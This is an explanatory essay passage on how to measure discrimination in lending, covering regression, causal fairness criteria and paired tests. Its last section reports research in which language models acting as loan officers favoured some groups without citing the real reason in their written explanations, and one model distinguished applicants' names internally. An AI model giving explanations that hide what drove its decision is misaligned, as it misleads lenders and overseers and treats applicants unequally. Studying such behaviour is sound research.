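Lenders look at far more than income. The formula can handle several features if the analyst combines them into one, with values such as "high income, light debt", but the combinations soon outnumber the applicants. Ten features with two values each already give 1,024 combinations. Researchers therefore usually turn to regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate contribution of each feature. For the loan example, a regression would return:

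Approval rate = 20% + 50 points if income is high + 10 points if in group A

This reproduces all four approval rates in the table, and the last term is the unexplained gap. With real data the fit is never exact, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how the features combine.

The best-known use of the method in lending began with a dispute about missing features. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to publish data about mortgage applications, and from 1990 the data included each applicant's race and income. The data showed that lenders in the Boston area refused Black and Hispanic applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants. Lenders objected that the data left out credit histories, debts and loan size relative to property value. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, tested this objection. As economists at the Federal Reserve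 Bank of Boston, they could ask lenders for the missing information on every application for a conventional mortgage from Black and Hispanic people in 1990, and on a random sample of 3,300 applications from white people.

The lenders were partly right, since minority applicants did have heavier debts and weaker credit histories on average. In the version published in 1996, according to a summary by the Boston Fed (2020), adjusting for such features reduced the gap in refusals from 18 percentage points to just over 8. Lenders refused 28% of minority applicants, but would have refused only 20% of white applicants with the same characteristics. The 1992 version gave different figures, 17% for minority applicants and 11% for white applicants, partly because it used the other baseline, estimating how often lenders would refuse minority applicants who had the characteristics of white applicants.

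Munnell and colleagues also found that the unequal treatment occurred among applicants with blemished records. Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with unblemished records, but more than four in five borrowers had at least one blemish. Lenders could excuse a high debt ratio or a late payment if they saw compensating strengths, and they seemed more willing to do so for white applicants. Žliobaitė and colleagues imagine a similar decision-maker, who adds a fixed bonus that changes the outcome only for people near the borderline.

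### When a legitimate feature is missing

The unexplained gap includes the effect of any unrecorded legitimate feature that affects decisions and differs between the groups. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias.

The loan example could be entirely a product of this bias. Suppose the lender also looks at debt and treats both groups identically:

| Income | Debt | Approval rate, both groups | Applicants from A | Approvals from A | Applicants from B | Approvals from B |
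|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Light | 90% | 560 | 504 | 240 | 216 |
| High | Heavy | 40% | 140 | 56 | 160 | 64 |
| Low | Light | 50% | 150 | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| Low | Heavy | 10% | 150 | 15 | 450 | 45 |
| **All** | **All** | | **1,000** | **650** | **1,000** | **400** |

The totals and the approval rates at each income level are the same as the original lender's. For example, 560 (504 + 56) of group A's 700 high earners get a loan, which is 80%. Someone who knew only applicants' incomes would report an unexplained gap of 10 points, while someone who also knew their debts would report no unexplained gap.

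Critics of the Boston study argued that it omitted variables, misspecified its model, used data with errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. Browne took into account the concerns of some of the strongest critics in a reply also titled *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, and still found that race affected an applicant's chances. A reply of this kind can account only for features that someone has thought of and measured.

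The same problem arises in research on prices. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied loans that investors buy with a guarantee from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, and loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Someone other than the lender bears most of the default risk on these loans, so the lender has little reason to charge one borrower more than another for it. Latino and Black borrowers nevertheless paid higher interest rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. Fintech lenders, which rely more on software and less on loan officers, had similar disparities on loans with a Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantee, but smaller ones on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

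But the interest rate is only part of a loan's price. Borrowers can also pay "discount points", an upfront charge, for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found racial gaps in interest rates, but differences in discount points offset them. Lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same menu of rates and points, but the two groups tended to choose different combinations, perhaps because they had different amounts of cash available. A researcher who left out discount points would have mistaken the gap in interest rates for a gap in price.

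Their data covered FHA loans, and discount points may not explain the gaps in other loans. CU Times' *Expanded HMDA data shows racial disparities persist in mortgage lending* (2022) reports on a later study by Popick that added up interest, points, lender credits and fees. In present value, Black borrowers paid $1,583 more over 30 years than similar white borrowers on a $200,000 conventional loan to buy a home, and $542 more on an FHA loan of the same size.

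### Human and algorithmic mortgage decisions

The most detailed recent work on refusals finds a much smaller unexplained gap than the Boston study did. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential records that include credit scores for nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019.

Their data also record what an algorithm recommended. US lenders run most applications through automated underwriting systems, programs from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA that assess risk and recommend whether to approve. The programs may not consider race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. The final decision belongs to the lender, which can apply stricter standards of its own. Bhutta and colleagues could therefore compare the lenders' decisions with those of software that did not know an applicant's race. The table gives the extra refusals,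 compared with White applicants, in percentage points:

| Adjusting for | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3.1 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| The recommendation, credit score, debts, loan size, income, lender and other features | 2 | 1 |

The recorded features explain more than three-quarters of the approval gap between Black and White applicants. The unexplained part is 2 percentage points, down from about 8 in the Boston study. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the decline to better compliance with fair lending law.

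They also doubt that discrimination accounts for all of the remaining 2 points. Among applicants with the same recorded features, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White ones. The software had no access to applicants' race, so it must have been responding to something missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. In a second test, the researchers measured the strictness of each of the 100 largest lenders by how often it refused White applicants with given features. Strictness had a correlation of 0.63 with unexplained refusals of Black applicants, and the least strict lenders had almost no unexplained gap. Strict lenders' loans also went bad less often, even among borrowers with similar recorded features, which suggests that these lenders were screening for real risks.

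This is good evidence that unrecorded features explain some of the 2 points, but not that they explain all of them. A lender that refuses more people also has more opportunities to treat them unequally. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the software's recommendations showed almost no hidden difference in risk, yet unexplained gaps of 1 and 1.4 points remained. Lenders often attributed these refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. An applicant may leave the paperwork incomplete because a loan officer gave them less help, and survey data suggested that minority borrowers received poorer service. If so, adjusting for application quality would hide unequal treatment by the lender.

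Automation did not close the gap either. Fintech lenders had rates of unexplained refusal at least as high as those of other lenders. If prejudiced loan officers were the main cause, we would expect fintech lenders to have lower rates.

The adjusted gap of 7.8 points in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* is nearly four times the estimate of Bhutta and colleagues. Bhutta and colleagues note that two other research groups found gaps of 7 to 10 points without adjusting for credit scores, which the public version of the mortgage data omits. The missing scores may explain much of the difference between the recent estimates.

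### When an unjustified feature is included

Researchers should not adjust for everything they can measure. Suppose the labels "light debt" and "heavy debt" in the table with income and debt were changed to "lives north of the river" and "lives south of the river", with every number left the same. Suppose also that where people live has no bearing on whether they repay, but the lender favours northerners anyway. A researcher who adjusts for district will again report an unexplained gap of zero, but this time the adjustment hides 10 points of unjustified disadvantage.

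*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses this second error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias. Ayres's example comes from a 1971 US Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school diploma for jobs where it was of little use. The requirement excluded many Black workers. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would have shown a smaller racial gap, but only because the adjustment would have removed the effect of the rule the workers were challenging. Similarly, a study of redlining that adjusted for neighbourhood would find no discrimination.

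Some features are easy to rule out as explanations. Žliobaitė and colleagues found that "relationship", with values such as husband and wife, explained a large part of the income gap between men and women in one dataset, but only because it recorded their sex. Postcode is harder to judge because it may stand in for race but may also carry information about property prices, which matter to a mortgage lender. Leaving it out may make the unexplained gap too large, and including it may make the gap too small.

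The choice can also be abused. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that a decision-maker can game conditional statistical parity by labelling convenient features as legitimate. Like Žliobaitė and colleagues, it would leave the choice to the law or to independent experts. That prevents a lender from choosing the features that excuse its own decisions, but experts may disagree about income or postcode for the same reasons philosophers do.

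### Adjusting only for risk

A researcher might try to avoid the choice by looking at repayments instead of approvals. The economist Gary Becker proposed such an "outcome test". If a lender holds group B to a higher standard, the members of group B who get loans should be unusually safe borrowers and repay more often than borrowers from group A.

Jung and colleagues show how this test can fail. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone with a chance of at least 90% applies the same rule to both groups. Its Black borrowers will still repay 99% of the time and its white borrowers 95%, so the test will wrongly indicate a double standard. This happens because the test compares average repayment rates among all borrowers, whereas a double standard would show up among people near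 the cut-off.

Jung and colleagues propose "risk-adjusted regression" instead. The researcher first uses all the available information to estimate each applicant's risk of default, then regresses approvals on group membership, adjusting only for that estimate. Finally, the researcher checks how much the result would change if decision-makers had known something the data do not record.

The first two steps distinguish the two versions of the table because they take a feature into account only as far as it predicts default. If heavy debt makes default more likely, applicants with heavy debt have a higher estimated risk. The method compares them with other applicants of the same risk and finds no gap, because the lender treats such people alike. If the second feature is a district unrelated to repayment, high earners on both sides of the river have the same estimated risk. The method then compares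 all high earners in group A with all high earners in group B, and the 10-point gap reappears.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of being frisked (the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk) were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. A regression that adjusted for everything officers had recorded reduced this ratio to 1.2. The risk-adjusted ratio was about 2, higher than the unadjusted one.

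Two facts explain the increase. The white people officers stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon, with an estimated chance of 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. The ordinary regression had also adjusted for features such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. The disparities persisted when the researchers assumed an unrecorded factor that could triple the odds both of a frisk and of finding a weapon.

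In the same paper, Jung and colleagues simulated stops in which race played no part in the decision to frisk. The ordinary regression correctly showed almost no effect of race. The risk-adjusted regression correctly showed that Black and Hispanic people had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of a frisk at equal risk, because officers were responding to features that had little to do with weapons. The ordinary regression is therefore better suited to finding direct discrimination, and the risk-adjusted one to finding indirect discrimination.

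Lending is a harder case than police frisks in one respect. Researchers learn whether people repay only if a lender approved them, so they must estimate the risk of refused applicants from approved ones with similar files. If a loan officer heard a good explanation for one applicant's late payments and a poor one for another's, the two files may look identical although the risks differ. The method will then underestimate the risk of the applicant the loan officer refused. Police data have a similar gap, since officers find weapons only on people they search. The third step can show only how strong such hidden knowledge would have to be to change the result. The risk estimates may also be less accurate for one group than the other.

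The method also requires a decision-maker with a single measurable goal. Besides the chance of default, a lender may care about how much it would lose in a default or how soon a borrower is likely to refinance. The researcher can adjust for these too, but that may reintroduce included-variable bias.

Even between people at equal risk, the direction of a gap can change with the level of risk. In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but did the reverse at high risk. In a single average, which group appeared worse off would depend on how the researcher weighted the levels of risk.

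A more basic limit is that the method can miss statistical discrimination. Jung and colleagues include race and sex in the estimate of risk, since leaving them out can distort it. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that omits sex overstates women's risk. But the two loan applicants described earlier, whose files were identical apart from ethnicity, had default risks of 8% and 12%. The method treats them as different risks, so a lender that approved the first and refused the second because of ethnicity would show no approval gap at equal risk.

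## Tracing how group membership reaches the decision

The unexplained gap of 10 points in the loan example could come from loan officers marking down applicants from group B, or from debts that the analyst never recorded. The explained gap of 15 points comes from group B's lower incomes, which also have causes. Whether the lender is biased depends partly on these causes and partly on what "biased" means.

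### Three senses of bias

To a statistician, an estimate is biased if it tends to miss in the same direction. A credit model is biased in this sense if it predicts a default rate of 12% for group B when the true rate is 8%. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define bias more broadly, as any systematic deviation from a norm, so statistical error is only one kind of bias. A lender that approves a smaller share of applicants from group B than from group A deviates from a norm of equal approval rates, whether or not anyone should accept that norm.

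Neither meaning determines whether anything is wrong. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. If racism at the university holds minority students back, a model trained on its records will correctly predict that they will do worse. The prediction is statistically unbiased, but it reflects the racism rather than the students' own qualities.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* observes that people who call an algorithm biased usually imply that someone ought to fix it, so using the word only descriptively invites misunderstanding. In the normative sense, bias is an unfair causal process by which group membership affects a decision.

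In this sense, whether a difference counts as bias depends on how it arose. Suppose two lenders both have the approval rates in the loan example. At the first, loan officers deduct points from anyone they believe belongs to group B. The second applies the same rule about income and debt to everyone, and group B has heavier debts. The first lender is biased, but the second is biased only if something unfair caused those heavier debts.

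### A causal graph of the loan example

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow represents a possible direct effect of one variable on another. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that drawing an arrow allows for an effect, which may turn out to be zero, whereas leaving one out rules the effect out, so the missing arrows are the strongest assumptions in a graph.

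A graph of the loan example might contain an applicant's group, income, postcode and region of birth, as well as the lender's decision. Group membership and the decision could be connected in four ways:

| Route | What it could mean |
|---|---|
| Group → decision | The lender responds to group membership itself |
| Group → income → decision | Being in group B lowers people's incomes, and the lender counts income |
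| Group → postcode → decision | Landlords keep group B out of some districts, and the lender counts the district |
| Group ← region of birth → income → decision | More of group B comes from a region where everyone earns less |

The last route is different because one of its arrows points towards group. Region of birth is a common cause because it affects both which group a person is likely to belong to and how much they earn. As far as this route is concerned, someone from group B would have earned no more if they had belonged to group A but been born in the same place. Researchers call the resulting link between group and decision "spurious", although the differences in income are real.

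Causal graphs can treat postcode in different ways. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, discuss a city where race affects where people live because housing is segregated. Plečko and Bareinboim instead list postcode as an example of something that the protected attribute does not influence. If a lender refuses people because of their postcode, the same refusals are therefore an effect of group membership in the first kind of graph and a spurious association in the second.

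### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

To measure these routes, analysts ask what the lender would have decided if an applicant had been different in some respect. Let D(a) mean that an applicant would get a loan as a member of group A, and D(b) that they would get one as a member of group B. Let I(b) be the income they would have as a member of group B. Then D(a, I(b)) means that they would get a loan if the lender treated them as a member of group A but their income stayed at its group B level. The approval gap has three parts:

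Direct effect = P[D(a, I(b)) | B] − P[D(b) | B]

Indirect effect = P[D(a) | B] − P[D(a, I(b)) | B]

Spurious effect = P[D(a) | A] − P[D(a) | B]

Each P[... | B] is a share of the people who are actually in group B. The definitions come from Plecko and Bareinboim's *Mind the Gap* (2024), with two signs reversed so that the parts add up to the gap. The direct effect comes from changing how the lender treats group B while keeping its members' incomes the same. The indirect effect comes from then also changing their incomes. Any remaining difference between the groups is spurious.

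Suppose that group, income and decision are the only variables in the loan example and that they have no common causes. Then:

P[D(b) | B] = 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

P[D(a, I(b)) | B] = 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

P[D(a) | B] = 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

P[D(a) | A] = 65%

The direct effect is 10 points, the indirect effect is 15 and the spurious effect is zero. The direct and indirect effects match the unexplained and explained gaps, respectively, but only under certain assumptions.

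One assumption is that nothing affects both group and income. If region of birth accounted for the whole difference in incomes, the 15 points would be spurious. A common cause can also hide an effect. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) invent an employer who hires just under 6% of applicants with a criminal conviction and just over 5% of those without one, so convictions seem to do no harm. But nearly all the men have convictions, hardly any of the women do, and the employer prefers men. The employer hires 6% of men with convictions and 20% of men without, compared with 1% of women with convictions and 5% of women without. If men and women were equally likely to have convictions, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with convictions and 12.5% of people without.

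Another assumption is that no unrecorded factor affects both income and the decision. A third is that the lender's treatment of group B lowers its members' chance of approval by the same amount at every income. In the earlier variation where only group B's high earners were at a disadvantage, the formulas above give a direct effect of 10 points. The unexplained gap was larger, at 13.75 points, because the method of Žliobaitė and colleagues averages the two groups' approval rates.

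If effects simply add up, there is a shortcut: multiply the effects along each route, then add the routes together. In the loan example, membership of group A adds 10 points directly. It also raises the chance of a high income by 0.3, and a high income adds 50 points:

10 + 0.3 × 50 = 25 points

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the lender treats everyone with the same income and debt alike, adding debt to the graph reduces the direct effect to zero, and the 10 points move to the route group → debt → decision. Any effect through postcode also counts as direct until postcode is added. A direct effect therefore does not prove direct discrimination, because the graph may just be missing an intermediate step.

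### Deciding which routes are fair

A lender who knows the size of each effect still has to decide which ones to remove. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) let the analyst mark a variable as "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if a chain of arrows runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If income is the only resolving variable in the loan example, the income route is acceptable and the direct and postcode routes are not.

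Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptical viewpoint, because every route is suspect until something justifies it. Under their alternative, the benevolent viewpoint, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a variable the analyst has marked as a proxy, such as postcode or any record of the applicant's group. This viewpoint is easier to apply to a model with hundreds of features, but it doesn't account for any proxy the analyst overlooks.

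Kusner and colleagues propose a stricter criterion called counterfactual fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair to an applicant if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group, allowing for everything else about them that would then have been different. For an applicant from group B with features x:

P[D(b) | x, B] = P[D(a) | x, B]

Under this criterion, group membership may not affect the decision by any route, including through income. To apply it, an analyst infers an applicant's underlying characteristics from their file, then works out what the file and the decision would have been if the applicant had belonged to a different group.

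Suppose that belonging to group A would raise people's incomes without changing their rank within the group. The top 400 people in each group would have high incomes whichever group they belonged to, and the bottom 300 would have low incomes. The middle 300 would have high incomes in group A but low incomes in group B. A counterfactually fair lender would have to approve the middle 300 of both groups at the same rate, even though those in group A earn more. To identify these people, the lender would need more detailed records than "high" and "low." Overall approval rates would then be equal too, so in this case the criterion leads back to statistical parity and the same complaint of reverse discrimination.

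Even a lender that predicted every default correctly could fail the criterion. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, who then default on loans because they have no job. Group membership is a cause of default in that world, so a lender that refused exactly the people who would default would be making decisions that depended on group membership.

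Deleting the protected attribute does not satisfy counterfactual fairness either. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives another example, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and so do members of one race, though they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges that race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that also includes race in its model can subtract race's influence on colour and isolate aggressiveness.

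Kusner and colleagues also tested the criterion on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from test scores and earlier grades. The typical prediction error was 0.873 when the model also used race and sex, and 0.894 when it did not. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. The loss of accuracy was modest, but these models are fair only if the assumed causal graph is correct.

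Nabi and Shpitser judge whole routes instead of single variables. They define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive trait along routes that someone has ruled out. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) writes such a path-specific effect as:

Unfair effect = E[Y(1, 0; ρ) − Y(0)]

The set of unfair routes is ρ. In the first term, the trait is set to 1 along those routes and to 0 along all others. In the second term, it is set to 0 along every route. If ρ contains every route, removing the effect for each individual amounts to counterfactual fairness. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows this for a closely related definition.

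The same route can be fair in one setting and unfair in another. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a physical fitness test on which men and women tend to score differently. An employer may have good reason to use it when hiring builders, but not when hiring accountants.

To remove an unfair effect, Nabi and Shpitser adjust the model so that it describes a hypothetical fair world as close as possible to the real one. The predictions then have to average over any feature affected by an unfair route, which discards the information that feature carries about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct the feature instead. If unfair pay lowers incomes in group B by $3,000 a year, their method would treat a group B applicant who earns $30,000 as earning $33,000, and one who earns $50,000 as earning $53,000, so the lender can still distinguish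 between them.

Plečko and Bareinboim ask the analyst to list which of the direct, indirect and spurious effects are justified by business needs. They call this list the business-necessity set, after the legal defence, and require every effect outside it to be zero. Depending on the set chosen, the requirement can range from forbidding only direct effects to forbidding all effects (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024, *Causal Fairness Analysis*).

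A cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a much larger difference in decisions. In an example from *Mind the Gap*, a company has hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. An algorithm that predicts hiring from sex alone, and accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being hired, will accept every man and no women.

Lenders face the same problem. Suppose high earners have a 95% chance of repaying and low earners 85%, and the lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance. With the incomes in the loan example, the average chance of repayment is 92% in group A and 89% in group B, a difference of 3 points. But because of the cut-off, the lender approves all the high earners and none of the low earners, so the approval rates are 70% and 40%, a difference of 30 points.

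Whether this is acceptable depends on how far the business justification extends. Under "strong" business necessity, the effect of group on the score must match its effect on actual repayment, and the cut-off may then add any amount to that effect. Under "weak" business necessity, the cut-off may add nothing to it, so 27 of the 30 points would be unacceptable. Few lenders with a fixed cut-off could meet the weak version. To do so, this lender would have to refuse some applicants with a 95% chance of repaying or accept some with an 85% chance.

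The criteria disagree about most of the routes in the loan example:

| Route | Kilbertus and colleagues, if only income is resolving | Kusner and colleagues | Plecko and Bareinboim, if only indirect effects are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group → decision | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Group → income → decision | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| Group → postcode → decision | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| Common cause of group and income | Not tested | Not tested, unless the common cause is itself protected | Unfair |

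Path-specific criteria have no column because they can give any of these answers, depending on which routes the analyst rules out.

### When unfair pay explains part of the income difference

In the loan example, 70% of group A and 40% of group B have high incomes, a difference of 30 points. Suppose pay discrimination by employers causes 10 of those points, so that 50% of group B would have high incomes without it. Since a high income raises the chance of approval by 50 points:

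Effect through unfair pay = 0.10 × 50 = 5 points

Effect through other income differences = 0.20 × 50 = 10 points

The 25-point gap now has three parts:

| Route | Points | Where any unfairness begins |
|---|---|---|
| Group → decision | 10 | With the lender, unless an unrecorded legitimate feature explains it |
| Group → unfair pay → income → decision | 5 | With employers |
| Group → other causes of income → decision | 10 | Depends on what those causes are |

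Discrimination by employers has left 100 members of group B with low incomes instead of high ones, and about 50 of them miss out on a loan as a result. The lender applies the same income rule to them as to everyone else. Chiappa and Gillam note that a later link in a causal chain may carry unfairness only because an earlier link is unfair. If employers stopped discriminating, income would affect the lender's decision just as strongly, but the gap would shrink by 5 points.

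An analyst who marks income as a resolving variable accepts all 15 points of the indirect effect, while one who insists on counterfactual fairness rejects them all. Path-specific methods can separate the 5 points from the other 10, but they require an estimate of how much employers underpay group B, which a lender's own files are unlikely to contain.

### Whether the lender must answer for unfair pay

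The lender can say that it did not set anyone's wages. Similarly, Plečko and Bareinboim write that in the Berkeley admissions case, society may be "guilty" of discouraging women from applying to some departments without the university itself being discriminatory.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* develops this defence using a case much like the loan example. A bank's algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears after adjusting for income, assets, education and credit history. Injustice at school, at work and in housing has left the minority worse off on all four measures. Many accounts of algorithmic bias imply that the bank acts wrongly, because they assume that anyone who causally contributes to an unjust situation does wrong. The paper argues that an outcome can be unjust even if most or all of the individual acts that produce it are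 permissible.

It also argues that regulators and campaigners may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it, because otherwise they are imposing their will on others. On this view, they may call the algorithm biased only if they can justify to every reasonable person that using it would wrongfully cause or worsen unjust inequality. When reasonable views conflict, the least demanding one prevails, which favours the lender and disadvantages the refused applicants. This standard limits only what others may demand of a lender. The lender might still have a duty to do more, for example if Hellman is right that people have a reason not to compound earlier injustice.

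Kusner and colleagues are more willing to make demands of lenders. They discuss businesses owned by women that do worse because prejudiced customers avoid them, and admit that it may sound unfair to make banks lend to these businesses as if they were equally likely to succeed. But they hope such loans might increase the number of successful businesses owned by women, which could weaken the prejudice over time. They offer no data to support this, and the loans could backfire if many borrowers defaulted.

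Fazelpour and Danks distinguish biases in the world that data describe from biases in how people measure it, which helps to narrow the disagreement. Unfair pay is a bias in the world. An underpaid applicant has less money for repayments, and treating their $30,000 income as $33,000 does not give them another $3,000. Correcting for unfair pay is therefore likely to make the lender's predictions worse, and someone has to pay for the extra defaults.

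Suppose instead that a prejudiced debt collector records payments from group B as late when they arrived on time. The error is in the measurement, and correcting it would improve the predictions. A lender that knew about the false records would have little excuse for relying on them, even though it did not create them. When the cause is unfair pay, the lender can reasonably object to bearing the whole cost of the employers' wrongdoing, but that does not make the 5 points fair to the applicants.

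### What the graph takes for granted

All these calculations depend on someone having drawn the right graph, and more data would not always help. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on the recorded variables can determine in every case whether a score shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof compares two imaginary worlds:

- In one world, the protected attribute affects a feature, X1, which affects the outcome. The best score uses only X1.
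- In the other, the attribute affects the outcome without passing through X1, and the outcome affects another feature, X2. The best score is the sum of X2 and the attribute itself.

In both worlds X1 equals X2 plus the attribute, and the records and scores follow exactly the same pattern. If X1 is a resolving variable, the score is acceptable in one world and discriminatory in the other. The patterns match only if the numbers cancel exactly, and when they don't, we can sometimes use the records to tell the two worlds apart. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors.

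Claims about individuals need even stronger assumptions. The records in the loan example cannot confirm that people would keep their rank if they changed group. Some high earners in group B might have earned little in group A, for example if their business serves group B's community. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not generally verify such assumptions, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They recommend treating a causal model as provisional. The formulas also assume that group membership can be a cause, which some scholars dispute for race.

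Even with the right graph, the recorded data may not determine the size of an effect, which researchers then call "non-identifiable". Suppose financial knowledge raises people's incomes and also helps them prepare a convincing application, but nobody has recorded it. If unfair pay makes it harder for members of group B to reach a high income, those who do may have more financial knowledge than high earners in group A. Their better applications would then offset some of the lender's unfair treatment, and comparing applicants with equal incomes would understate the direct effect.

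Nabi and Shpitser insist that nobody can remove a non-identifiable effect without further assumptions. In high-stakes decisions, they would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than apply a faulty correction. *PC-Fairness* (2019) partly addresses the problem by calculating the highest and lowest values that an effect could have. In the loan example, a range of 4 to 13 points would show that there was a direct effect, while a range of −3 to 13 points would leave open whether there was one.

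Mathematics cannot settle which arrows are unfair. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes decisions about which variables to mark as resolving or as proxies as "deliberate judgment calls". Lam (2025), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, connects these judgements to politics. People who blame unjust circumstances for differences between groups tend to think that the data are biased and that different groups should have similar outcomes. Those who put the differences down to individual choices are more likely to trust the data and want equal treatment for people with similar qualifications.

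In the loan example, someone who blames circumstances might suspect that unfair schooling accounts for much of the remaining 10 points of the indirect effect, while someone who emphasises choice might doubt that unfair pay accounts for even 5 points. Evidence about wages and schools could bring their estimates closer, but they could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the lender may count income.

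## Choosing what to hold fixed when testing for the effect of race or sex

Drawing a causal graph of lending requires assumptions about employers, schools and housing. A more modest approach is to test only whether the lender's decision would change if the applicant's race or sex were different and everything else were the same. In a paired test, researchers submit two files that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compare the decisions. Income, debt and repayment history are the same in both files, so they cannot explain a difference in the decisions. Regression studies of mortgages can never rule out other explanations in this way, because the groups may differ in something that wasn't recorded.

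In the loan example, a researcher could resubmit all 1,000 files from group B with the group changed to A and the incomes left alone. The original lender would approve 500 of them instead of 400, and this difference of 10 percentage points is the direct effect calculated from the causal graph. However, the researcher needs to justify holding the incomes fixed.

### Language models as loan officers

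Researchers can send software as many copies of a loan application as they like, whereas a human loan officer might notice two identical files. Much recent work therefore tests large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 invented loan applications to seven models released in 2025. They had another language model read a few applications and suggest features that might affect the decision, rather than listing the traits to test in advance. That model then rewrote each application in two versions, one that emphasised the feature and one that played it down or removed it.

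Five of the seven models approved women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men with otherwise identical applications. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minority applicants by 3.7 or 6 points, depending on how the application signalled ethnicity, and QwQ-32B by about 2 points. Three models also favoured applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points.

The models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and these figures cover only features that they seldom cited as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues set the limit at 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where religion changed the decision. In one pair, it refused one application because of the ratio of debt to income, but approved the other on the grounds that other strengths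 outweighed the same ratio. Anyone who read only the explanations would have thought that both decisions were based on debt.

A lender therefore cannot rule out discrimination by reading a model's explanations. A mention of race also does not prove that race affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often described loan applicants' backgrounds as irrelevant, and the researchers counted even those statements as mentions.

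Rewriting an application sometimes changed more than the intended feature, and a quality check discarded 42% of the candidate features, partly for that reason. Some odd combinations still passed the check, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia. A model might react to the odd combination as well as to the religion.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used a stricter design and found no effect of race. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same credit score, income, location and loan, and gave one applicant in each pair a typically white name and the other a typically Black one. Google's Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the first group and 27.13% of the second. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. In 12 of these it approved only the applicant with the white name, and in 10 only the applicant with the Black name:

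Approval gap = (12 − 10) / 1,500 ≈ 0.13 percentage points

If a coin toss had settled each of the 22 pairs, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would occur 83% of the time. This calculation, McNemar's test, leaves out the other 1,478 pairs because they cannot show which group the model favours.

Two other models also treated the groups alike. But Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma still distinguished the names internally. The numbers representing the two applications in a pair moved further apart as the model processed them, until the final step. When the researchers strengthened this difference in a smaller sample, the model refused nearly all of the 32 white-named applicants it had approved. A finding of no difference in a paired test therefore applies only to the files and instructions tested, and a lender that changes its instructions should test again.

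A test of final decisions can also miss unequal treatment earlier in the process. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on processing mortgage applications, including identifying deposits that might have come from abroad. When deposits carried non-English names, the models suspected a foreign origin in 74% of cases. If a lender asks for more paperwork whenever a model flags a deposit as possibly foreign, some applicants will face extra demands because of a name, even if approval rates are equal.

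### Telling a model to ignore race and sex

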